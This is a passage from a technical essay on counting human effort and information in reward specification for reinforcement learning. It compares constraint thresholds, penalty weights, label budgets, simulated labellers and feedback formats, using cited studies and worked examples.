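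The grid was coarse, with seven values over a hundredfold range, so neighbouring values were about a factor of two apart on average. One of the two successful pairs of weights included 0.1, the smallest value on the grid, so good settings may have existed below the range as well as between the points. Each combination also had only one training run, so a good setting could have failed by chance. An engineer who found two successes among 49 would probably search more finely around them, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search would help. The multipliers could move in much smaller steps than the grid and outside its range.

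The constrained agents also trained more than three times as long. Their five limits include the three from the grid, so an agent can meet those three and still reach the tile, at least after 10 million steps. So the 343 agents must have failed because of their weights or their shorter training. Training a few of them for longer would have shown which of the two was the cause.

The bigger problem for comparing human effort is that a grid search is machine work too. A person writes a short loop and waits. In the experiments, the constraints used about a twentieth of the simulated experience and got a better result, but nobody timed a person adjusting the three weights by hand, which is the work that constraints are meant to save. In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) argues that the longer training is worth it because the designer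 goes through fewer revisions. That is plausible, but it is a judgement from experience and not something the experiments measured.

Somebody also has to choose the multiplier's settings. Roy and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that very frequent updates based on old data made the multipliers overshoot. They updated the multipliers every 2,000 steps in the arena, but at every step on the larger map, with a step size 600 times smaller. A multiplier can also swing back and forth, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller to damp the swings. Some methods also cap the multiplier. To choose the cap, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed values between 0.3 and 1,000 in every environment, and the chosen caps ranged from 1 to 30.

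The cap doesn't always matter. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, found that removing it from their algorithm reduced performance by only 0.3% on average. Finding settings takes little effort per task when they carry over from one task to the next like this. Otherwise, the designer has replaced a search for penalty weights with a search for multiplier settings, and a fair test should count the effort of either search in the same way.

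### Finding a value for the threshold

Roy and colleagues show how much hidden work can go into setting a threshold with an example from Zhang and colleagues, who trained six simulated robots to walk under a speed limit. To set each limit, Zhang and colleagues first trained an agent without any constraint for a million samples, using a standard algorithm called PPO, and took half the speed it reached. The resulting thresholds, which nobody could have guessed from a description of the robots, ranged from 20.14 for a humanoid to 151.99 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah.

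This preliminary run may take little of a person's time, but it provides information about what the agent can achieve, so the designers of a competing reward function should see its results too. The researcher should also report any thresholds tried and abandoned.

Roy and colleagues claim that event rates make this preliminary stage unnecessary. That holds for lava, since a person can say what 1% of the time means without training anything. It doesn't hold for every event, because the detector may itself contain a number that has to be set, such as the speed limit in a detector for speeding. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, tested three walking and running robots whose permitted rate of speeding was zero, but the speed limit was half the top speed of a PPO agent that had trained for 10 million steps. The preliminary run was still necessary,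 and its result went into the cost function instead of the threshold. Someone also had to choose the arena's speed limit, minimum energy level and viewing angle.

Even a clear rate may be unachievable in a new environment. Roy and colleagues required success in 99% of attempts in the arena but only 80% on the larger map, where they also tightened the lava limit from 1% to 0.1%. The lower success requirement suggests that somebody considered what an agent could achieve there, but they did not record how much work that decision took in their experiments.

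Even when a limit comes from outside, as with the electric car's battery, the designer may spend a lot of time building a detector that measures the right thing. In a simulator the detector can be a few lines of code, because the lava's location is already stored in the program. The arena agent's observations included 25 simulated probes of the ground for lava and a signal indicating whether the agent was standing in lava. A physical robot would need sensors and software to provide the same information.

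### Cost functions learned from safety labels

Detectors for some events are hard to write. Chirra and colleagues give the examples of aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, which depend on all the surrounding cars. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) argues that people find it easier to recognise unsafe patterns in recorded behaviour than to give numerical values for a cost function. A program can learn the cost function from such judgments, but then much of the work behind the threshold is labelling.

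Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used this approach on Alpaca-7B, a language model that was meant to answer questions helpfully without doing harm. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmfulness comparisons and safety labels.

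The marks are necessary because comparisons alone cannot support a threshold. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the cost of every answer leaves all its predictions unchanged, and a limit of 0 on that scale would have no fixed meaning. The marks fix the zero point. If $C(y)$ is the cost of answer $y$, the cost model takes the probability that a person marks it unsafe to be

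$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C(y)}}$$

A cost of 0 means a 50% chance, a cost of 2 about 88%, and a cost of −2 about 12%. The program fits the cost model to the comparisons and the marks together. When Dai and colleagues used only a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less, so the comparisons also helped reduce harm.

They still had to choose a threshold by hand. Their constraint is $\mathbb{E}[C(y)]+d\le 0$, where a larger $d$ demands safer answers on average. This limits the average cost, whereas the arena's limits are rates. Suppose 90% of answers cost −1 and 10% cost 5. The average is −0.4, which satisfies the constraint with $d=0$, although one answer in ten is harmful. A designer who wants at most 1% harmful answers cannot calculate the right $d$ from the formula and would have to train a model and check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback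 with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the constraint.

Dai and colleagues collected labels in three rounds. Each prompt received three to six answers, which form between 3 and 15 pairs. If people judge every pair separately, with two comparisons per pair and one mark per answer, each prompt needs 9 to 36 judgments. A count of labels leaves out the work of researchers, who inspected a tenth of the labels and, from the second round, wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

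Asking about helpfulness and harm separately produced more consistent labels. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.5% of answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.1%. The three cost models correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of answers as safe or unsafe. A tight limit on a learned cost can therefore be more precise than the cost model's estimates.

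Dai and colleagues also compared their multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 1 and 2 gave the best balance, but none of the seven did as well as the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers. The search covered only one weight, so the coarse grid is less of a problem than in the arena, though values between 1 and 2 might have come closer. Both methods used the same learned reward and cost models, so the multiplier saved work on balancing the two but not on labelling.

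Chirra and colleagues counted how many recorded attempts their method needed to learn a cost function in simulated robot and driving tasks. The labeller sees only attempts with enough situations that did not appear in earlier ones. In some tasks it marks the whole attempt safe or unsafe, and in others it judges every step.

| Task | Attempts shown (average) | Judgments per attempt | Total judgments |
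|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot with a forbidden area | 647 | 1 | 647 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 4,170 | 1 | 4,170 |
| Car on a blocked road | 6,242 | up to 100 | up to about 624,000 |
| Rolling robot avoiding obstacles | 7,892 | up to 1,000 | up to about 7.9 million |

The number of attempts differs by a factor of about 12 between the first and last tasks, and the number of judgments by a factor of about 12,000. At four seconds each, roughly the pace of the backflip labels, 7.9 million judgments would take nearly 8,800 hours. People would probably watch each recording and mark only the collisions, which could be much faster. In the experiments, a simulated labeller made all the judgments by consulting the cost function already written for each task, and it made no mistakes. The counts measure how much feedback the method used, but converting them into human hours would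 require a study of real labellers.

With these labels, the agents reached at least about 80% of the performance of an agent that knew the true cost function in 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. This standard is demanding because Chirra and colleagues compared their agents' average result with the other agent's best run.

Labelling whole attempts saves judgments but makes the learned cost less accurate. The labeller marks an attempt unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, so the program has to infer which steps were unsafe. It gives every step the label of its attempt and treats a step as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe attempts than in safe ones. Some harmless steps appear mostly in unsafe attempts, so the program misclassifies them and the agent becomes too cautious. Chirra and colleagues raised the threshold to compensate, which improved performance. However, they had assumed that the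 threshold was known in advance, and someone now has to tune the increase. Raising it too far could make the policy unsafe.

Several robots can also share a learned cost function, which spreads the labelling time across them. Chirra and colleagues used cost functions learned with a simple rolling robot to train a four-legged robot on the same two tasks, without new labels. On the obstacle task, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, under the limit of 40, and its reward was 1.20, compared with 1.45 for a robot trained on the true cost function.

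## Matching the number and cost of human labels

The simplest way to compare label-based methods fairly is to give each method the same number of labels. This works well when every method learns from the same kind of label, but less well when the kinds differ. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, compared methods that learn from ratings of single clips with methods that learn from comparisons of two clips, counting each rating or comparison as one label. They point out that a person giving comparisons would have to assess twice as many clips for the same number of labels.

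In simulations, the new rating method, R4, learned faster than all four rivals on three of six robot tasks and reached higher final scores on four. Three of those rivals learned from comparisons, each of which requires watching two clips. If the budget had counted clips watched, these rivals would have received half as many labels, and R4's lead over them would probably have grown.

### The same number, the same hours or the same money

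A label budget can also fix the hours people spend or the money they receive. The 5,000 video-game comparisons that cost about $36 in the 2017 experiments took about five hours. Suppose a person could also demonstrate the task by steering the agent, that each demonstration takes ten minutes, and that a skilled operator earns $50 an hour. The three ways of matching then give very different tests:

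| Held equal | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Time for the demonstrations | Cost of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5,000 | 5,000 | 833 hours | about $41,700 |
| Hours | 5,000 | 30 | 5 hours | $250 |
| Money | 5,000 | 4 | 40 minutes | about $33 |

The figures for demonstrations are invented, and other figures would change the size of the gap. The gap would disappear only if demonstrating took as little time and skill as clicking on the better of two clips. Matching hours works better when the same people do both jobs, but if a project hires different people for each, matching money is better because pay also reflects their skill.

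Even among comparisons, some labels take more time and provide more information than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* found that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips, while for longer clips, labeling time grew roughly in proportion to length. Comparing longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. A researcher could therefore report fewer labels by using longer clips, without reducing the time people spent labeling.

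Earlier studies had asked people to compare whole attempts. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those studies but less than ten times as much human time, so comparing the methods by number of labels overstates the difference in human effort.

### Six kinds of feedback, 10,000 of each

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test with equal numbers of labels. It compares six kinds of feedback, with 10,000 instances of each kind in each of ten simulated environments. Six of the environments have robots that walk, run, hop or swim, one is a robot-arm task and three are driving tasks.

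No person gave any of this feedback. For each environment, the researchers trained several agents on the built-in reward function and kept the four best as experts. They cut recordings of up to 50 steps from different stages of the experts' training, so the recordings included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. A program then produced the feedback:

| Feedback | What a person would do | What the program did |
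|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score a recording from 1 to 10 | Divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands |
| Comparison | Choose the better of two recordings | Chose the one with the higher total reward, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | Show good behaviour | Ran the experts from a saved starting point and kept the best attempt |
| Correction | Improve on a given recording | Paired the recording with an expert's better attempt from the same start |
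| Description | Say how good a type of situation and action is | Grouped similar steps into 10,000 clusters and gave each its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Say which of two such types is better | Compared the average rewards of two random clusters |

The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each kind of feedback. The models for ratings and descriptions learned to predict the number given, and those for the other four kinds learned to predict which item was better, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers treated each demonstration as better than a recording of random behaviour. They then trained new agents on each reward model and averaged the results over five repeats.

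Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on the swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. On the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant, the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

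Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback and measured how closely each reward model's scores followed the true reward. The errors reduced this agreement more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions, which increased the advantage of descriptions. Demonstrations had lower agreement to begin with and changed less. The effect on the trained agents was less consistent. Moderate errors sometimes improved them, particularly when the feedback consisted of corrections, perhaps because the errors stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between recordings.

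A reward model's agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the trained agents performed. On Ant, the reward models agreed closely with the true reward but the agents did badly. On the humanoid robot, agreement was lower, but some agents came close to the experts. Researchers comparing feedback should therefore evaluate the trained agents as well as the reward models.

The errors were also milder than some human mistakes. The program reversed a comparison only when noise in the rewards changed the order, which happened mostly with similar recordings, but a person may also click the wrong button when the difference is obvious. For demonstrations, the program slightly altered the recorded positions and actions, whereas a poor human demonstrator would produce a different attempt. The ranking of the six kinds under noise therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to imitate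 error.

The ranking of the kinds of feedback may also depend on the size of the budget. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, every kind performed worse, but comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions dropped noticeably. This is weaker evidence than the main test because it had three repeats instead of five, and because the smaller sets kept the rating bands and clusters computed from all the data. A person giving only 500 descriptions would have to describe broader types of situation than the program did. Still, testing only a budget of 10,000 cannot show which kind of feedback is best when labels are scarce.

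Collecting the same number of each kind of feedback takes very different amounts of human effort. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 11 hours. The 10,000 demonstrations contain up to 500,000 steps of expert control, and a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike a person's is hard to steer. Descriptions are even harder to obtain, because each one assigns an exact reward to an average of many sensor readings and joint torques. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people would be difficult. Their results show that a program can learn rewards from all six kinds of feedback, but the kinds that did best may be among those that take people the most effort to provide.

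### The reward function behind a simulated labeller

Metz and colleagues used a simulated labeller, a program that took its answers from each environment's built-in reward function. The demonstrations also depended on this function, because the experts had trained on it. Somebody had therefore designed a reward function before the first label existed, and an experiment that reports only the number of labels leaves out this work.

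OpenAI's backflip function, for instance, took two hours to write. A simulated labeller could use it to produce 900 comparisons almost instantly, and a report might then list 900 labels and no human time. A full account would include those two hours. Anyone who had already written the function could also train the robot on it directly, without labels.

The design work behind simulated labels matters little when all the methods in a test learn from the same labels. It matters a great deal when one method learns from simulated labels and another from a reward function that a participant writes during the test, because the researcher counts the participant's time but not the work behind the labels. The scoring is also uneven if the researcher judges the final behaviour by the reward function used to generate the labels. The agent trained on labels has then learned indirectly from the scoring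 rule, while the participant has to guess the rule from a description of the task.

A simulated labeller can also use information that people don't have. The standard reward functions for simulated robots penalise large torques, which nobody can see in a video. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* removed this penalty from its tasks for that reason.

Simulated labellers allow hundreds of experiments that would be too expensive with people, but the results need checking. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

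### How real labels compare with simulated ones

In the 2017 experiments, researchers trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks with either 700 comparisons from people or 350, 700 or 1,400 from a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On every task except Ant, 700 human labels were as effective as roughly 350 to 700 simulated ones, depending on the task. On Ant, human labels were more effective than simulated ones.

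With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to a reward later, which made learning easier. Labels can therefore change how easily an agent learns as well as what it learns.

On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons generally worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers list three possible reasons why human labels were less effective: people made mistakes, different contractors judged by different standards, and labels arrived at an uneven rate, so that too many covered similar situations. A simulated labeller that answers every question correctly and immediately has none of these problems.

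The difference can be large in either direction, as in Qbert and Enduro. In Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent seldom passes another car by chance, so it has little reward to learn from. Human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same learning algorithm on the game's own score.

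These results give a rough way to convert simulated labels into human time. If a simulated experiment needs 1,000 comparisons, a similar task might need 1,000 to 2,000 from people. The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, so the work would take between 50 minutes and 2 hours 47 minutes. Qbert and Enduro don't fit this kind of estimate, so a pilot with real labellers is safer than a fixed conversion.

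The timing of labels also matters. In one test, the researchers collected every label at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, because the agent later reached situations that no label covered. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on for a long time. Two methods with the same number of labels can therefore benefit from them very differently if only one can collect labels throughout training.

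### Ratings from people and the workload they report

Kharyal and colleagues also tested their rating method with eight people. Seven of them rated clips of Reacher, a simulated arm that moves towards a target, and six rated clips of Hopper. Participants could choose how many rating levels to use, replay clips and skip any they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and some assigned only one clip to a particular level.

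The simulated ratings in the same paper were much more evenly spread across levels because the researchers chose equal numbers of clips from each one. A program can do this by rating a large pool of clips and keeping only the ones it needs, but a person would spend effort rating clips that are never used. Even so, agents that learned the Reacher task from human ratings did only slightly worse than those that learned from simulated ratings.

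The value of the human ratings depended strongly on the learning method. On Hopper, R4 reached an average score of 1,410, compared with 724 for an older method trained on the same ratings. A researcher who used the older method would conclude that ratings are much less informative, although the human effort was the same.

Each reward model learned from 100 ratings, drawn at random from the 159 that participants gave for Reacher or the 115 they gave for Hopper. Participants also read instructions and rated practice clips, with no limit on the number, and the whole session took about an hour. The reported budget of 100 ratings therefore leaves out more than a third of the main ratings on Reacher and all the practice.

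After the rating task, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a job felt. Its six questions cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, insecurity and success, and participants answered each on a scale from 1 to 7. The average overall workload was 2.05. Mental demand and effort scored highest among the five questions about strain, at 2.29 each.

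A score of 2.05 suggests that these participants found the work easy. It does not show that ratings are easier than comparisons, because nobody in the study gave comparisons. The researchers introduced the questionnaire partway through, so the first three participants did not answer it. Seven of the eight participants had expertise in computing, mostly in AI or reinforcement learning, and people new to simulated robots might find the clips harder to judge.

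Other evidence on which kind of label is easier to give is mixed. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people reported less mental effort when giving ratings than when giving comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* found that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on robot tasks. These findings may be compatible, since a person may find it easy to call a clip "good" or "bad" and still apply those words differently an hour later.

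Workload is also hard to use as a budget by itself. The questionnaire measures how demanding a session felt, so its scores don't add up as hours or dollars do, and we can't tell from them whether two hours at a workload of 2 are equivalent to one hour at 4. Workload works better as a check on a test with equal hours. If two groups each spend an hour and one reports twice the workload, their effort probably was not equal.

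### Asking questions that people can answer

How much effort a label takes depends on the question as well as the label's format. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge into traffic, which could be anywhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

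They trace such questions to a common method called volume removal. The robot keeps a set of goals that the person might have and looks for a question whose possible answers are all equally likely, given that set. The answers may be equally likely because the person has a clear preference that the robot cannot yet predict, or because the clips are so alike that the person has to guess. Volume removal scores both kinds of question equally. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives its highest possible score even to a question that shows the same clip twice, which can teach the robot nothing.

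The alternative chooses the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the goal. This favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. Questions with identical clips get the lowest score instead of the highest. The method needs no separate rule to make questions easy, because an answer that is partly a guess gives the robot less information about what the person wants.

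In two user studies with a real robot arm, people preferred the approach that used these questions, and it learned reward functions more efficiently than the alternatives. This preference suggests that the questions took less effort, though it doesn't show how much time they saved. Choosing questions well can also reduce how many are needed. If people compare near-identical clips for one method and answer clear questions for another, giving both methods 100 labels doesn't equalize the effort or the value of the answers.

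The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the question's expected information gain. The robot stops when the cost of every remaining question exceeds its expected gain. Suppose the designer values a second of the person's time at 0.05 bits. If every question takes four seconds, each costs 0.2 bits, and the robot stops when no remaining question is expected to provide more than that. The result depends on the rate somebody chooses, much as a designer has to choose a cost threshold.

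### Choosing the format by its cost

A robot can use the same reasoning to decide what kind of feedback to request. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for robots that know their main task but not which side effects to avoid. A household robot might know how to reach a door without knowing that it shouldn't break a vase on the way. The robot can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. In some versions the person also says how serious the harm would be.

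The robot first groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on a carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor. It then asks most often about groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions. To choose a format, it considers how much it has learned from that format so far, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to answer. It also somewhat favors formats it has rarely tried. It updates its predictions after each round and continues until it has used up its budget.

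Suppose a correction provides 0.9 units of information and takes 3 units of effort, and the person answers half of the requests for one. The expected information per unit of effort is 0.9 × 0.5 / 3, or 0.15. An approval provides 0.2 units of information and takes 1 unit of effort, and the person answers 90% of requests, which gives 0.18. The robot should therefore ask for an approval, even though a correction provides much more information. If the person answered 80% of requests for corrections, the expected information per unit of effort would rise to 0.24, and the robot should ask for a correction instead.

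Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method on four simulated tasks: crossing a city, avoiding vases, pushing a box and playing the Atari game Freeway. They compared it with several alternatives, including always using the format that took the least human effort and always using the one the person was most likely to answer. On each task, their method caused about as much harm from side effects as the best alternative, or less. In the city, where the robot could damage grass, its trips had an average cost of 49.2 units. The average was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew all of them in advance, so most of the extra cost came from avoiding damage.

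The method solves part of the problem of unequal effort, because an answer that takes more effort uses up more of the budget. But an expert has to set the effort and the probability of an answer by hand, or the robot has to learn them from the person beforehand. If the expert underestimates the effort of a correction, the robot will ask for too many corrections, and the experiment will understate how much effort they take. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that people answer correctly and immediately, and that their willingness to answer never changes, although a real person may tire after fifty requests.

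In these experiments, a program simulated the answers on three tasks, and the answers for Freeway came from existing recordings of people's play and eye movements. Nobody gave live feedback, and the paper lists user studies as future work. The effort people need to give each answer hasn't been measured, so for now the method only shows how to use a limited amount of effort sensibly when those figures are known.

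### Dividing one budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Once each kind of feedback has a price, a researcher can divide a fixed budget among several kinds. Companies that train language models do this when they decide how many people to pay to write example answers, called demonstrations, and how many to pay to compare answers. Neither an even split nor buying only the cheapest kind is necessarily best, because an early demonstration can make later comparisons more useful.

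Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come before the robot's questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, since the robot doesn't choose its content. But the robot chooses its questions, and it can choose better ones if it already has a rough idea of the goal. They present a proof that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. The argument is straightforward for a single question but less secure for a long series, because the robot picks only the best next question, and they note that this shortcut comes with no guarantee for information gain.

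Simulations by Anand and Saisubramanian suggest that a researcher cannot assume one order of demonstrations and corrections is best for every task. Asking for demonstrations before corrections led to less harm with a smaller budget on the box-pushing task, but demonstrations worked better after corrections on the vase task. These results don't contradict the proof, since their robot used a different learning method and chose where to ask for demonstrations.

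Methods that combine several kinds of feedback also need a fair baseline. Metz and colleagues averaged the reward models from all six kinds of feedback and trained agents on the result. The combination matched the best single kind on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average single kind on Walker2d, another two-legged robot. It also used 60,000 instances of feedback, while each single kind used 10,000. To show that mixing helps at equal cost, a study would have to compare a mixture with a single kind that receives the whole budget, and try several ways of dividing that budget among the kinds in the mixture.

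## Counting the bits in each specification

Labels, hours and dollars measure what people put into a specification, while bits can measure how much information they communicated, whether through a formula, a percentage or a label. But researchers use "bits" for three different quantities, and comparing the figures for two channels makes sense only if both measure the same quantity.

Message length is the number of bits needed to write down what the person sent. Information about the intended reward is how much the message narrows down what the person wants. The training signal is the stream of rewards the learner receives during training.

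The training signal usually gives by far the largest count. In the arena where Roy and colleagues searched for penalty weights, each agent received a reward at each of 3 million steps. Stored as 32-bit numbers, those rewards would take up 96 million bits. But a short formula with three hand-set weights produced all of them, so they contain no information about the designers' goal beyond what was already in the formula and its detectors. The same is true of rewards learned from labels. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games for 50 million steps each, with at most 6,800 comparisons per game. The reward model scored every step, but those 50 million scores per game added no information about the goal beyond what was in the comparisons and demonstrations.

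The size of the training signal still matters for learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a language model learning to predict text can gain up to 16 bits from each token early on and about 3 bits later. A model that learns only whether it solved a long problem gains at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may take more than 10,000 tokens. At that length, it gains about 30,000 times less per token than the 3 bits from predicting text. An attempt yields a full bit only when the success rate is 50%, because a more predictable result carries less information. Grading each attempt with a 32-bit number would raise the maximum to 32 bits, though a model might be able to use only a few of them.

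Pass-or-fail training nevertheless works well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is because every pass-or-fail bit bears on the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern other things, such as exact wording. The essay is openly speculative and contains no measurements of its own, but the distinction applies to human feedback too, where a useful count has to include only the bits that bear on the goal. For example, a recording of someone steering a robot arm holds thousands of bits about joint angles, few of which may have anything to do with the goal.

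### Entropy and information gain

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Suppose a robot considers eight reward functions equally likely to be the one a person has in mind. The entropy is 3 bits, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. If one of the eight had a 90% chance and the other seven shared the remaining 10% equally, the entropy would be about 0.75 bits.

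Information gain is the expected fall in this uncertainty after an answer. For a reward $r$ and an answer $c$,

$$I(r;c)=H(r)-\mathbb{E}_c\big[H(r\mid c)\big]$$

Suppose the person compares two clips, and four of the eight candidate reward functions favour each clip. If the person never makes mistakes, the answer rules out four candidates and reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. That is the most information a choice between two clips can provide. If seven of the eight candidates favoured the same clip, the robot could usually predict the answer, so the expected gain would be 0.54 bits.

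Mistakes reduce the gain further. Suppose again that the candidates split four to four, but the person's answer is wrong 10% of the time. The four candidates that agree with the answer then have a 22.5% chance each, and the other four keep 2.5% each. The remaining entropy is 2.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. In general, when the two answers are equally likely beforehand and a share $e$ of answers is wrong, the gain is

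$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

One wrong answer in ten therefore removes nearly half of the information. At $e=0.5$ the person is guessing and the gain is zero.

Labelling errors lower the figure of 900 bits for the backflip labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* fits its reward model on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so at least 5% of all answers would be wrong. That limits the gain to 0.71 bits per comparison, or about 640 bits for all 900. The real figure was probably lower, because reaching this maximum requires both answers to be equally likely on every pair. Labellers could also call a tie, which raises the maximum for an error-free comparison to 1.58 bits if all three answers are equally likely.

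The hand-written backflip function takes about 1,600 bits as OpenAI printed it. Without the spaces, line breaks and descriptive names, the same formula fits into 62 characters, or about 500 bits:

```python
-o[7]*(1+.3*o[0]+.1*(a[0]*o[8]+a[1]*o[9]+a[2]*o[10])-.05*o[5])
```

| Quantity | Hand-written function | 900 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | about 1,600 bits as printed, about 500 shortened | 900 bits, ignoring ties |
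| Information about the intended reward | unknown | at most about 640 bits, if 5% of answers are wrong |
| Training signal | a reward at every step | a reward at every step |

Renaming the variables makes the function shorter than the set of labels without changing the robot's rewards. The amount of information in the function is unknown because its length does not show how many other reward functions its writers would have accepted.

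### Three thresholds and three weights

The arena is a cleaner example because the two specifications differ only in a few numbers. Choosing a threshold to the nearest percentage point means picking one of about 100 values, which takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. The three thresholds, for the marker, lava and energy, take about 20 bits. Choosing each penalty weight from a list of seven values takes $\log_2 7$, or 2.8 bits, so three weights take about 8.4 bits.

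The weights take fewer bits to specify than the percentages. But they were much harder to find, because the designers could state the percentages directly, while none of the 343 combinations of weights worked.

Message length counts only the bits needed to name a choice that someone has already made. Naming one option out of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, but finding a good one by trial and error can take up to $n$ attempts, so each extra bit can double the search. With two requirements, two of the 49 pairs of weights worked. Narrowing the 49 pairs down to those two takes only $\log_2(49/2)$, or 4.6 bits, but the experimenters trained 49 agents to find them. With three requirements, no combination in the grid worked. A grid with 100 values per weight would have made the two messages equally long, at about 20 bits, but training an agent for 3 million steps on each of its million combinations would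 have taken 3 trillion steps.

Thresholds can hide a search as well, as with the speed limits that came from a preliminary training run.

Both counts also start after somebody has written the detectors, so they exclude the knowledge inside them. The indicator function for lava takes only a few characters in the formula, but on a physical robot it might refer to an image classifier trained on thousands of labelled photographs. Adding the detectors' code to both messages would lengthen them equally, perhaps by thousands of bits, and make the 11.5-bit difference between them look trivial. Message length would still omit the search for the numbers, and the difference in search would be as large as before.

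The missing knowledge also explains why labels seem wasteful by comparison. With an error rate of 10%, 38 perfectly chosen comparisons could in theory supply the 20 bits in the three thresholds, and at four seconds each they would take about two and a half minutes. Real experiments use hundreds or thousands, some of them on pairs whose answers were easy to predict. A reward model that starts without detectors has to learn from the labels both what lava looks like and how much of it the person will tolerate.

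### A written reward as a choice from a set

To count information instead of characters, a researcher needs a rule that links people's feedback to what they want, whichever channel they use. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes such a rule. It treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who usually picks an option that leads to good behaviour.

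Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of options and $\psi(c)$ the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. The probability that a person with the intended reward $r$ chooses $c$ is

$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses well. At 0 the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two clips and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Other kinds of feedback differ in their options and in how those options translate into behaviour:

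| Feedback | Options | Behaviour an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or leave it alone | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any path that fits the instruction |
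| Written reward function | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does with it in the environments used for testing |

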